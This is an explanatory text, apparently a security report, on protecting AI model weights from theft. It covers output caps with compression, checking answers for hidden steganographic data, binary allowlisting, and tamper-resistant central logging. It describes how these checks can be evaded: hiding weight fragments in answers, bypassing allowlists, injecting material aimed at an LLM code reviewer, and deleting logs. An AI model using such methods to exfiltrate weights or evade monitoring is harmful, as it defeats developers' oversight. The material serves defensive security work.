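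Greenblatt based his estimate of lifetime output on economics. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter, or weight. A developer that expected to generate far more tokens than it used in training would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. He therefore expected a company's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and possibly fewer. He acknowledged that the argument is weaker for cheaper models designed for mass use.

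A 1 TB model with 16 bits per weight has 500 billion parameters, so the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives 10 trillion training tokens. If the model generates the same number over its lifetime, its output at 17 bits per token is about 21 TB, or 21 times the size of the weights. A cap that allows all of this output would not prevent theft, so the proposal depends on shrinking the output.

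Greenblatt proposed to do so with two data centres. The inner one holds the strong model. The outer one deals with customers and holds a weaker model, which the developer can afford to lose and has trained to imitate the strong one. A request then passes through these steps:

1. The outer centre gives the customer's request a number and sends it in.
2. The strong model writes an answer. The inner centre compresses it by arithmetic coding, a method that spends few bits on whatever the weaker model would have predicted and more on surprises.
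3. The inner centre sends out the compressed answer with the request number.
4. The outer centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the text and passes it to the customer.

In Greenblatt's optimistic case, tokens compress to an average of 0.1 bits each, so the 10 trillion tokens take up 125 GB instead of 21 TB. A billion tokens a day take up 12.5 MB, and capping outgoing data at that level increases the time needed to steal 100 GB from 47 days to about 22 years. He called himself "radically uncertain" about how much compression was possible. Customers' prompts, rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning do not have to leave, which reduces the total further.

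He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop every theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He noted that he was not a security expert and that none had reviewed the post. He also pointed out that an intruder who cannot remove the weights may still run the model where it is, without the developer's monitoring.

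When *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that small leaks add up. At 128 bytes per session, leaking a 0.64 TB model would take 550 months with 10 million sessions a month, but only 5.5 months with a billion. The reply conceded that the method makes sense only if total output and the weights are similar in size, and called this reasonably likely for a company's most capable model.

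*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* presents a paper by Roy Rinberg, Annabelle Michael Carrell and colleagues, who returned to the idea two years after Greenblatt's post. They too identify the volume of data that customers must receive as the main obstacle to a low limit. The discussion also describes how the cap could help in the extreme case of a state seizing a data centre. Tamper-proof enclosures and a slow outbound link could together give the owner time to recover the machines before the weights were gone.

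### Checking what the answers carry

Compression reduces the channel's capacity, but an intruder who controls the servers may still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers (steganography). Simple filters look for long strings of numbers or for text to which a language model assigns low probability. Rinberg and colleagues consider both filters easy to evade and propose checking whether the model produced each answer.

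The method relies on how a language model generates text. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and a stream of pseudorandom numbers then determines the choice. The stream's starting value, called the seed, fixes all the numbers that follow. A separate, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore work out which token should have come next. An intruder who alters the text to carry hidden data has to depart from those choices.

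Honest servers occasionally produce tokens that differ from the ones the checking server expects, because different hardware and software round numbers in slightly different ways. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest machine was to produce each token, and flags those that rounding does not plausibly explain. It can process a finished answer in parallel, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating one. The check requires a trusted machine with access to the weights, so the developer has another system to protect in the enclave.

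Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, they report that an intruder who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the channel, making a theft more than 200 times slower. In their example of a 1 TB model on servers that send out about 1 TB a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the model's effective size were 100 GB, however, it would take only about 20 days at the same rate.

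The method helps more when the channel is narrow. At the fictional developer, 0.5% of 2.1 GB is about 11 MB a day, and at that rate 100 GB would take almost 26 years to leave. This estimate assumes the result holds for a model many times larger than any in the test.

The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another for the 30-billion-parameter model. For every million honest items checked, those rates would produce 10,000 and 100 false alarms respectively. The method also doesn't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, since the checking server would reproduce the same answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues the work on detection with tests that let a defender examine the evidence continuously without raising the rate of false alarms.

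### Egress limits in practice

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls in its ASL-3 protections. They limit the outbound rate and let security systems block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights. The SL5 draft instead calls for a hardware cap that works even when detection fails.

Anthropic's announcement did not give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also reported that introducing the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems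 and why.

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly restrict legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work.

Whether a plain volume cap is practical depends on the use. A cap of 50 GB a year lets through about 64 million tokens a day at 17 bits each. That is a lot of text for a research group to read, so a low cap looks practical and effective for an enclave used for internal work, though it would hamper research that has to move large files out. A public service with a billion tokens a day would need more than 15 times as much, so the sceptics are right about a plain volume cap in that case. Greenblatt's compression would reduce the service's output to about 4.6 GB a year, but only if 0.1 bits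 per token is achievable.

RAND warns that limiting outbound data may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. Under the tenfold rule, a 20 GB model has an effective size of 2 GB. At 400 KB an hour, a thief could copy it in about seven months instead of 28 years. The public service in the example sends out 2 GB in less than a day.

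## Binary allowlisting: deciding which programs may run

Binary allowlisting acts when a program is about to start, much earlier than an egress limit, which matters only after an intruder has reached the weights. A binary is a program in the form that a processor can run, as opposed to the source code that people write. Most laptops start almost any binary the user opens and rely on antivirus software to recognise the harmful ones. An allowlist lets only approved binaries run, so it also blocks harmful programs that no antivirus company has seen yet.

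Binary allowlisting applies default deny to programs instead of connections. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its basic allowlisting rule from NIST's catalogue of security controls: identify the permitted programs, deny all others, and review the list at a set interval.

### One decision on a laptop

Santa is an open-source tool that controls which programs may run on a Mac. Google created it in 2014 to protect its own computers. Santa's original creators later founded North Pole Security, which began its own version in 2024. Google stopped maintaining the original in 2025 and, on its project page, encourages users to move to an actively maintained version such as North Pole Security's.

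According to North Pole Security's current project page for Santa, the tool uses a system extension to monitor attempts to start programs and a local database to decide whether to allow them. Other components notify the user when a program is blocked and fetch settings from a remote server. North Pole Security says a laptop that loses contact with its management server continues to enforce the last rules it received.

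Suppose an employee of the fictional developer opens a downloaded file that claims to be an invoice viewer. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* describes the sequence that follows:

1. macOS holds the program while Santa examines its contents, its signature and its location.
2. Santa looks for a matching rule, starting with the most specific kind. It applies the first match and ignores any broader rule.
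3. If no rule matches, Santa checks the folder and the signature. It blocks a program in a forbidden folder and can also block one with a bad signature. It then allows a program in an approved folder.
4. If the program is still unknown, the result depends on the laptop's mode. Monitor mode allows it, lockdown mode blocks it, and standalone mode holds it until the user approves.
5. Santa remembers an approval, so the same program starts faster next time. After a block, it usually shows the employee a notice.

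In lockdown mode, the invoice viewer stops at the fourth step. Santa records the attempt either way, and the company can send these records to its central log.

Administrators can also block a program without notifying the user. North Pole Security advises them to do this sparingly, because an employee who does not know why a program failed may waste a lot of time looking for the cause.

### How a rule recognises a program

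A rule can identify a program by its contents, its publisher or the place it came from. To check the contents, allowlisting tools use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. To identify the publisher, they use code signing, in which the publisher signs the program with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature against the publisher's certificate to see who released the program and whether someone has altered it since.

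| Type of rule | What it allows | Main weakness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code directory hash | One version of one signed program | Works only for signed programs with certain protections | New rule for each version |
| File hash | One exact file | Breaks with every update | New rule for each version |
| Signing identifier | One named program from one publisher, in any version | Admits a harmful update | Low |
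| Signing certificate | Everything signed with one certificate | Admits whatever a key thief signs | New rule when the certificate changes |
| Publisher identifier | Everything one publisher signs | Admits products nobody has examined | Very low |
| Path | Everything in one folder | Fails if an intruder can write to the folder | Very low |
| Installer | Everything an approved installation system has delivered | Admits whatever enters that system | Very low |

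Santa checks the first five kinds in the order shown, then the path. Microsoft's App Control for Business, which does the same job on Windows, can trust programs that a designated installer puts on the machine. On Linux, the open-source tool fapolicyd normally trusts files that the system's package manager installs.

The narrowest rules take the most work. Suppose the fictional company's staff use 300 applications from 80 publishers, and every application receives an update each month. Rules based on file hashes would need 3,600 new entries a year. Rules based on signing identifiers would need 300 entries in total, and publisher rules 80. But a publisher rule might also admit a remote-control program that the company never meant to allow.

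Administrators can limit this problem by combining broad and narrow rules. North Pole Security gives the example of a company that trusts a publisher but does not want that publisher's cloud-storage product, which could carry files out of the company. One rule allows the publisher, and a more specific rule blocks the product. Santa applies the most specific matching rule, so the product does not start.

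Path rules are easy to write but do not check the file itself. NIST's 2015 guide to allowlisting, Special Publication 800-167, warns against relying on a path or file name alone unless strict access controls protect the files. On a laptop, an approved folder should therefore be one whose contents the user cannot change, so the downloads folder is a particularly bad choice.

Santa does not check whether a signing certificate has expired or been revoked. If someone steals a publisher's signing key, an existing rule for the publisher's certificate will match anything the thief signs until the company removes the rule. RAND cites a 2023 press report on the repeated hijacking of Microsoft's signing keys.

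Old versions of a program also keep their genuine signatures, including versions with known security flaws. A Santa rule can exclude them by requiring that the publisher signed the program after a certain date. Rules can also set conditions on the user's account or the instructions given to the program when it starts. An administrator can require the employee to touch a hardware security key before a sensitive tool runs. Some of these conditions must be checked each time, which can slow the computer if they apply to programs that start often.

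### From watching to blocking

A company that switched on lockdown mode with an incomplete list would stop its own staff from working. According to North Pole Security, most organisations therefore start in monitor mode and build the list from the programs people use. App Control and fapolicyd have similar modes, which record what they would have blocked. Organisations need to review the list before enforcing it, because it will include any malware already on a laptop.

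Introducing changes gradually also limits the damage from a mistake. An allowlisting agent affects every program on a computer, so a faulty update or rule released everywhere at once could disable all of a company's computers. A conference presentation by North Pole Security shows changes moving through several test stages before they reach 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all machines.

Employees will still need new software. North Pole Security's commercial management product, Workshop, lets a company choose between self-service approval, designated approvers and a vote among colleagues. In Santa's standalone mode, the user can approve an unknown program with a fingerprint, a security key or a password, and Santa then creates a local rule for it. This stops malware that tries to start unnoticed, but it gives much less protection when the employee believes the program is genuine, as with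 the invoice viewer, because the person who made the mistake also approves the program.

Santa also lets users leave lockdown temporarily. A developer who runs into an unexpected block can request a few minutes in monitor mode to finish an installation. The company decides who may do this and for how long.

Even a few permanent exceptions can let malware run. Suppose 20 of the fictional company's 1,000 laptops stay in monitor mode, and 50 employees chosen at random open the same malicious file. Each exempt laptop has a 5% chance of being among the 50, so the chance that the file runs on at least one is about 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With five exempt laptops, it falls to about 23%. Anthropic said in 2025 that it planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls and to track whether staff resolved them on time.

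Programmers pose a harder problem because they create new binaries whenever they compile their code, too many to approve by hand. Santa lets administrators mark the compiler, or the last tool in the build process, as trusted. When that tool writes a new binary, Santa creates a rule that allows it to run for six months, on that machine only.

A programmer who produces 50 new binaries a day will have about 6,500 locally approved programs after 130 working days. These approvals apply only to the programmer's own laptop, but Santa allows the programs because of the tool that created them, whatever the source code contained. The allowlist on a programmer's laptop is therefore much looser than one on a finance department laptop, and the company should not give both laptops the same access to its servers.

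### From reviewed source code to a running job

Servers are in some ways easier to control than laptops. They perform a limited set of tasks, and the company itself writes much of the software on them. Instead of judging each finished program, the company can require evidence of how it came into being. At the fictional developer, a new program for the weight enclave could pass through these steps:

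1. An engineer submits a change to the source code, with a cryptographic signature that identifies the author.
2. A second engineer reviews the change and approves it.
3. A build server turns the approved source code into a program and records its provenance: which source code it used, which build system did the work and how.
4. A signing service attaches the company's signature to the program and its provenance record.
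5. The enclave's scheduler checks both before it starts the job. If either is missing or wrong, the job does not run.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public framework for the third and fourth steps. Its first build level requires a provenance record. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and make the signing keys inaccessible to them, so that someone who controls one build cannot forge the record of another. RAND calls for SLSA Level 3 for all software at SL4.

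The fifth step is an admission check. For the software that runs its data centres, Google uses Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that a program comes from reviewed code and a verifiable build before the program runs. Many other companies schedule their jobs with Kubernetes, an open-source system that also has an admission stage. After Kubernetes has confirmed who is submitting a job and that they are allowed to, an added component can refuse the job, for instance because its software has no valid signature.

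An admission check happens before a job starts, so the scheduler may never check a program that the job downloads later. The server therefore needs its own allowlist, or a ban on new programs once the job is running.

Anthropic describes several parts of this chain among its ASL-3 measures. It requires signed changes and extra reviews for some code that concerns model weights or security, assigns teams to the most critical parts, and checks signatures in a build pipeline based on SLSA. It does not say which SLSA level the pipeline meets. To avoid slowing development, the company uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files.

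Automated review saves time but gives an attacker another target. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain material designed to compromise a language model that reviews it. They want all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks. People would review some or all of what the checks hold back. They acknowledge that current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

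A complementary method compares each running system with a known good copy, or "gold image". RAND includes frequent comparisons like this at SL3. The company prepares one correctly configured enclave server and records the hash of every file on it. If 79 of the 80 servers match this record and the other has an extra program, the security team can investigate that server.

Such a comparison finds changes after they happen, whereas an allowlist can prevent a program from starting. The comparison also detects changes to settings that an allowlist does not cover, such as firewall rules. But an intruder may have up to a day before the next nightly comparison, and comparing files does not reveal code that exists only in memory. The gold image needs strong protection because, if an intruder alters it, all 80 servers could receive the same malicious program and still match the image.

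The SL5 draft adds a check that does not rely on the server's operating system. When an AI chip starts up, it measures its software and signs the result with a key protected by its hardware. Another machine can verify that result before sending the chip any sensitive data, so a compromised server cannot pass the check just by reporting that it runs approved software.

RAND first lists strict application allowlisting at SL4, while Anthropic introduced a form of it for a target closer to SL3. The measures differ in that RAND's falls under supply-chain security and emphasises sandboxes, the confined environments in which people run untrusted code, whereas Anthropic's is a control on employees' devices. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer need not wait until SL4 to begin allowlisting.

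### When new code is the work

These procedures suit software that changes a few times a day, but a researcher may write a short program, then edit and rerun it many times in one afternoon.

Suppose 200 researchers at the fictional company each run 20 new or altered programs a day. If a colleague took 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 125 people. AI systems that write and run their own experiments would add many more programs. Ten changes a day to the software in the weight enclave would need only two and a half hours of review.

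The SL5 draft sets different rules for different places. In the weight enclaves, its control CM-7(5), adapted from the NIST rule for allowlisting, blocks all software by default and allows only tested and signed code to run. The testing must account for state-level attackers. The draft also prohibits interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results at once.

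Outside the enclaves, but still on the isolated SL5 network, staff can run code that has not had the full human review. In automated AI research, for example, a protected model may write and run an experiment, but only in a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The model's weights remain in the enclave. For software outside these confined machines, the draft applies the allowlisting principle more flexibly, to balance security against development speed.

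This arrangement works well for experiments that need only a model's answers, but it is much less convenient for research on the model's internal workings, which needs the weights. To follow up an unexpected result inside the enclave, a researcher has to write the next program elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and then run it. A few rounds of experiments that once took an hour could take days.

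RAND's interface with an output limit lets authorised users run any code next to the weights. The SL5 draft is stricter and does not rely on its own output limit alone. This makes sense against an attacker who might find a way around the limit or want to sabotage the model. For a developer that mainly fears theft by criminals, a well-enforced output limit may be the better choice, because researchers can keep working interactively.

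RAND emphasises allowlisting in sandboxes, while the SL5 draft lets unreviewed code run in confined machines. A developer can reconcile the two by fixing the set of tools in the sandbox and letting researchers vary only the experiments that run on them. An experiment could then use the approved scientific software but could not install a new tool for exploring the network.

AI coding assistants on ordinary laptops start compilers and other programs under the employee's account. A 2026 version of Santa, together with Workshop, can label one such assistant, Claude Code, and every program it starts, so administrators can write rules that apply only to programs with that label. For instance, a rule could block the assistant from using a file-transfer tool that the employee is free to use.

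### What an approved program can still do

Allowlisting controls which programs start but has much less influence over what they do afterwards. This matters especially in AI research, where people write much of their code in Python. A Python program is usually a text file that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. If the interpreter is approved, the operating system will start it whether the text file contains a training experiment or a search for passwords. On the 900 research servers, an allowlist that covers only binaries would therefore do little to restrict what most jobs do.

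Organisations can partly address this by extending control from whole applications to scripts, software modules and drivers, as the NIST text in the SL5 draft notes. A company can require signatures on scripts in the enclave, where they change slowly, but the same rule on the research servers would bring back the problem of reviewing 4,000 programs a day.

Documents can also contain code, such as the macros in Office files, which are small programs that run inside an approved application. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes a set of security measures called the Essential Eight. These measures treat macros separately from application control, the ASD's name for allowlisting. They require someone other than a macro's author to check that it is safe before the organisation signs it or puts it in a trusted location.

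Intruders can also do harm with tools already on the machine, such as the programs system administrators need to copy files, change settings and control other computers. This practice is known as living off the land. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) attributes recent changes to its application control requirements partly to attackers' growing use of such techniques. Since November 2023, organisations have had to apply Microsoft's recommended list of blocked applications at the second of the framework's three higher maturity levels. Previously, only the third level required this. Organisations must also review their allowlisting rules every year.

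A good allowlist also blocks some programs, even ones signed by a trusted company. If only a few administrators need a tool, the other laptops should not be able to run it. Santa can separately restrict access to files, for example by letting only the browser read its stored sign-in data. According to North Pole Security, this protects the data even when malware has got past the check on programs. It would make lateral movement harder at an AI developer, since intruders often look for credentials on the first laptop they reach.

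Poisoned updates are more difficult because they arrive through a channel the company trusts. In December 2022, an attacker compromised a package that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, depended on. People who installed a preview version of PyTorch for Linux in the last days of that month also received the malicious package. Many of them were presumably AI developers doing a routine installation. RAND cites the incident as a real example of an attack on AI software.

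An allowlist that specified the exact hash of every package would have stopped the new file, but one that trusted the installer would probably have let it through. Workshop can automatically approve binaries from several public software collections, including npm and Homebrew. This saves a lot of work but makes the company depend on the security of those collections.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its own store of packages, fixing the exact version of each and waiting before it accepts new releases. Waiting gives others time to discover a malicious release, but it also delays urgent security fixes. Anthropic mentions dependency scanning and package verification among its measures. For code that handles the weights, RAND would permit only a minimum of well-established outside software. At SL5, it accepts only software that the developer wrote itself or obtained from an extremely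 reliable source.

Provenance records can show that a program came from a certain version of the source code, but that version may contain a malicious change that a reviewer overlooked. An intruder who controls the build server could also insert malicious code during the build and have it signed with the rest. One defence is to rebuild the program on an independent server and compare the results, but this works only if the same source code always produces an identical file.

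A flaw in an approved program may also let an intruder run instructions inside the program's memory after it has started. No new program starts, so the allowlisting agent has nothing to check. The main defences are installing security updates promptly and using the operating system's protections. Separate monitoring may also detect unusual behaviour in the program.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI chips. Even if a chip accepts only signed operations, someone may be able to combine several permitted operations to extract data. They point to two possible solutions. The chip could verify the order of operations as well as each operation, as a 2024 research design does. Or the developer could limit the chip to larger, fixed blocks of code after verifying that they cannot leak data alone or in combination. The second approach does not depend on the chip's manufacturer,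 but it may complicate the developer's own software.

### Evidence of use and effect

The best official figures in this area come from Australia and measure adoption. ASD surveys federal government entities each year, and 180 of them, or 94%, took part in 2025. The entities rate themselves on the Essential Eight, from Maturity Level 0 to Level 3. Since July 2022, the government has required one large group, the non-corporate entities, to reach Level 2 in all eight measures.

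The share of entities at Level 2 overall fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, then rose to 22% in 2025. ASD attributes the drop mainly to the stricter requirements of November 2023, so it does not mean that organisations had dismantled their controls. For application control, the number of entities at Level 2 also rose between 2024 and 2025 but remained below the 2023 number.

The 22% is poor evidence about application control alone, because ASD sets each entity's overall level by its weakest measure. An entity with excellent allowlisting but poor backups would not count. ASD reports that, for seven of the eight measures, at least 46% of entities reached Level 2. Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents*, a news article on the survey, names application control, user application hardening and multi-factor authentication as weak points, "which only 34 per cent had implemented".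 Given ASD's figure, the 34% can apply to only one of the three, and the wording suggests multi-factor authentication. If so, at least 46% had application control at Level 2.

Even that would be a modest result for a measure that has been compulsory for many of these bodies for three years. It suggests that allowlisting is hard to maintain across a large and varied organisation. A weight enclave should be an easier place to start, since it runs far fewer programs than a government department and, in the fictional company's case, consists of 80 similar servers.

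A more encouraging example comes from North Pole Security, which says that Google used this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade without disrupting its developers' work. North Pole sells a product for managing Santa, so it has an interest in presenting the experience favourably, but its founders did create Santa at Google. The example makes it hard to argue that allowlisting is impossible in a company full of programmers, though it does not show how many intrusions Santa prevented.

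Anthropic's evidence is also limited. Its claim that allowlisting and EDR together block "less sophisticated malware" is cautious and fits a security target that excludes state-sponsored operations aimed specifically at the company. But it gave no figures for blocked programs, false alarms or successful bypasses, and because it described the two controls together, outsiders cannot tell how much allowlisting contributes.

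The Australian survey also cannot show whether entities with strong application control suffered fewer or less serious intrusions than similar entities without it. Only 35% of the entities said they reported to ASD at least half of the incidents they observed, so researchers comparing incident reports could easily mistake an entity that reports more of its incidents for one with poorer security.

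## Centralised logging: collecting a record an intruder cannot erase

An intruder who signs in with a stolen account and uses only approved programs can get past both the firewall and the allowlist. The machines along the way still log what happened, but the company has to collect those logs in one place before the intruder can delete them.

### Five entries from one night

Suppose the fictional developer's logs contain these entries:

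| Log | Time as recorded | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| EDR on laptop 602 | 20:58 | Remote-support program started; user Ortiz, finance department |
| Login node 1 | 01:06 | Account "okafor" signed in from address 10.0.6.2 |
| Login node 2 | 01:19 | Account "lind" signed in from address 10.0.6.2 |
| Build system | 01:44 | Change 5531 built and signed; Okafor wrote it, Lind approved it |
| Weight access | 02:10 | Evaluation job built from change 5531 read the whole model, 1 TB |

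None of these entries would look suspicious on its own. The helpdesk uses the remote-support program every day, the engineers often work late, the change has a separate author and reviewer, and an evaluation job has to load the model. Together they show that an intruder controlling a finance laptop signed in as two engineers, wrote a change under one name, approved it under the other and got the resulting program into the weight enclave. The weights have not left yet, so the egress limit gives the company time to act if anyone connects the entries.

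To connect them, the analyst has to convert the laptop's times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the other machines use. The laptop's clock is set four hours behind UTC, so its program actually started at 00:58 UTC, eight minutes before the first sign-in. The analyst also has to know that laptop 602 had the address 10.0.6.2 that night, which only the server that hands out network addresses recorded.

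### Which logs to collect

The ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) led agencies from eight other countries in producing *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024). The guide ranks 16 log sources in an office network by how likely attackers are to target them and how much harm would follow. Critical systems come first, internet-facing services second and identity servers third. User computers are tenth, and the servers that assign network addresses are fifteenth, although the example above depends on them. The guide says that priorities may differ between organisations.

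An AI developer would want at least these sources:

| Source | What it records |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Sign-ins, second factors and new permissions |
| EDR | Which programs started, and under whose account |
| Network flows | Which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent |
| Cloud and Kubernetes audit logs | Changes to machines, disks, network rules and jobs |
| Job scheduler | Which job ran on which servers, and for whom |
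| Build system | The author, reviewer and source code behind each program |
| Weight access | Who or what read the weights, when, and how much |

The ACSC recommends logging every operation on the cloud control plane, including those that only read information. It gives hypervisor hosts a lower priority, but an AI developer should rank them higher, along with the cluster's management controllers, because whoever controls them can cross the boundaries between jobs.

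The guide also gives low priority to industrial systems behind an air gap, unless malicious insiders are a concern. A developer that keeps model weights in an isolated enclave should not give the enclave low priority, because insiders are among the people most likely to reach the weights there.

RAND asks for a basic weight access log even at SL1, showing which account read the weights and when. At SL2 the log also covers changes to any code or settings that affect the system's security. Anthropic requires an employee who needs access to the weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company says this makes monitoring easier. For example, an analyst can check each access against the approvals and investigate any access that lacks one.

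### From a log entry to a search result

An entry from a login node reaches the analyst in several steps:

1. The login node writes the entry. The ACSC's list of useful details includes the time, ideally to the millisecond, the device, the user, the session, the network addresses and any command that someone ran.
2. A small program on the node sends the entry over an encrypted connection to a collector, a server that receives logs from many machines.
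3. The collector converts the time to UTC.
4. It puts the entry into a common format, so that the user's name, for example, always appears in the same field.
5. It adds information from other records, such as which laptop had the address at that moment and which employee owns the account.
6. It saves the entry in a central store and passes selected entries to the SIEM for analysts to search.

Converting time zones does not correct a wrong clock. If login node 2's clock were half an hour slow, Lind's sign-in would appear at 00:49, before the program on the finance laptop had started, and the analyst might dismiss a link between the two. The ACSC therefore recommends that all systems take their time from the same trustworthy source, with others as backups.

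The common format needs maintenance too, because software suppliers can change their logs without notice. If an update renames the user field, a search for "lind" may return fewer results without showing an error.

Logs also need to reach the SIEM quickly. The sequence in the example takes 72 minutes, so if the machines sent their logs only once an hour, the SIEM might not receive the sign-ins until after the malicious change had been built.

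### How much to keep, and for how long

Assume that each laptop produces 50 MB of logs a day, each research server 500 MB, and each build or enclave server 1 GB. The fictional company then collects:

1,000 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 + 80 × 1 = 600 GB a day.

According to the ACSC, organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before it does obvious harm. Default log retention periods are often too short. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and discovers an intruder after 200, it has lost the record of the first 170 days, including how the intruder got in.

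Eighteen months of logs at the fictional company come to about 329 TB. The company can reduce the cost by keeping recent entries in fast, searchable storage ("hot") and moving older ones to cheaper, slower storage ("cold"). If cold storage costs a tenth as much and the company keeps 90 days hot, the total cost is about a quarter of keeping everything hot. However, older entries take longer to search, and those searches usually happen during an investigation.

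The company can also send the SIEM only the most useful entries, as the ACSC suggests, but a filter may remove the entry that would have connected the others. Address assignments are easy to dismiss because they are numerous and dull. If the central store keeps the full record, an analyst can still look them up, even if no automatic rule uses them.

The company doesn't need to keep all its logs for the same length of time. Three-quarters of its log volume comes from the research servers. The weight access log is probably tiny by comparison, so the company could keep it for many years at little cost.

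### Staff and customers in the logs

A log detailed enough to expose an intruder also shows when employees work, which sites they visit and what they open. The ACSC says people should have access only to the logs they need for their jobs. It also recommends that organisations take legal advice on what they may record from employees' own phones, such as location.

RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, partly to deter theft. At SL4 it also calls for several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A company can do both by telling staff what kinds of activity it records and why, but not which patterns raise an alert.

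Deciding how much of customers' prompts to log is harder. Investigators of stolen weights can usually work from the customer's account, the time and the amount of text, without the text itself. But a developer also needs to look for misuse of the model, and RAND recommends examining a user's queries across many sessions, because an attack may be visible only when they are viewed together. That requires keeping some of the content, or at least a judgement about it.

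Privacy, rather than storage cost, is the reason for the fictional company to limit what it keeps. Its billion tokens of answers a day take up about 2 GB, a small addition to 600 GB of logs. Anthropic says its later review of conversations for harmful use is subject to retention and privacy constraints, but does not state in its May 2025 report how long it keeps them. It would be sensible to store prompts separately from the security logs, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date.

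### Making old entries hard to change

The simplest protection is to forward each log entry immediately, so that a copy is already elsewhere if an intruder tries to delete the original. If a server instead sends its logs every five minutes, an intruder who gains control of it may have up to five minutes to delete the evidence of how that happened.

The central store then has to refuse changes. At SL2, RAND requires a system that lets machines add entries but not edit them. Hashes, which allowlisting tools use to recognise programs, can also help to show whether anyone has got round this rule. The store calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

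*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the new entry, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the previous hash and H is the function that calculates it. If someone alters Lind's sign-in, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly save the latest hash on a separate system.

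The people who run the servers should not also be able to delete the servers' logs. Otherwise a dishonest administrator, or someone with an administrator's password, could do damage and then delete the evidence. The ACSC recommends allowing only staff with a justified need to change or delete logs, keeping backups, and logging access to the logging system itself.

At SL4, RAND calls for hardware instead of software to prevent changes to the logs, for example a data diode leading to a separate network with no other outside connections. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. The enclave can send log entries through it, but an intruder in the enclave cannot receive a response to a command sent the same way. The sender also cannot receive confirmation that an entry arrived, but numbering the entries lets the receiving side detect gaps.

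Sending logs outside the protected zone would break the egress limit. The fictional company's enclave produces 80 GB of logs a day, more than RAND's example cap (5% of the model's size) would allow out in a year. Even compressed to a tenth of their volume, the logs would use up the year's allowance in just over six days. An intruder could also hide pieces of the weights in log entries. The log network therefore has to be treated as part of the protected zone, with the same guards and the same limit on what leaves it. Analysts can work inside it, or the network can send out only short alerts. A thousand 1 KB alerts a day would use less than 1% of the cap.

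None of these measures guarantees that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. An intruder who controls a server can make it send false entries or stop sending any. The defender can compare the server's log with records from other sources, such as network flows, and should investigate if entries suddenly stop.

### The log store as a target

The ACSC warns that a SIEM attracts attackers because it holds a lot of information and can be a single point of failure for detection. Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since 2021, searched its victims' logs for successful sign-ins. A central log store would give such a group the same information for the whole company, including which accounts read the weights. The ACSC therefore recommends keeping logs on a separate or segmented network and separating the SIEM from ordinary office systems.

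It is much safer for machines to send their logs to the collector than for the collector to fetch them. At the fictional company, a collector that fetched logs would have to be able to open connections to all 2,000 machines, including the enclave servers. An intruder on a laptop who took over the collector could then reach any enclave server in two steps, compared with five for most of them before. The firewall should block every connection that the collector tries to open to the machines, and the enclave should have its own collector.

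### Storm-0558 and the log that few victims had

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts around the world. They took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. Microsoft, which hosted the email, calls the group Storm-0558, and several sources link it to the Chinese state. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the results of a US government investigation into the intrusion.

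The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The intruders used it to forge tokens, which mail servers accept as proof that a user has signed in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open government and business mailboxes too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Its security staff had used the log to list every application that opened the department's mail, and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything unusual. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts. It had produced false alarms before and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

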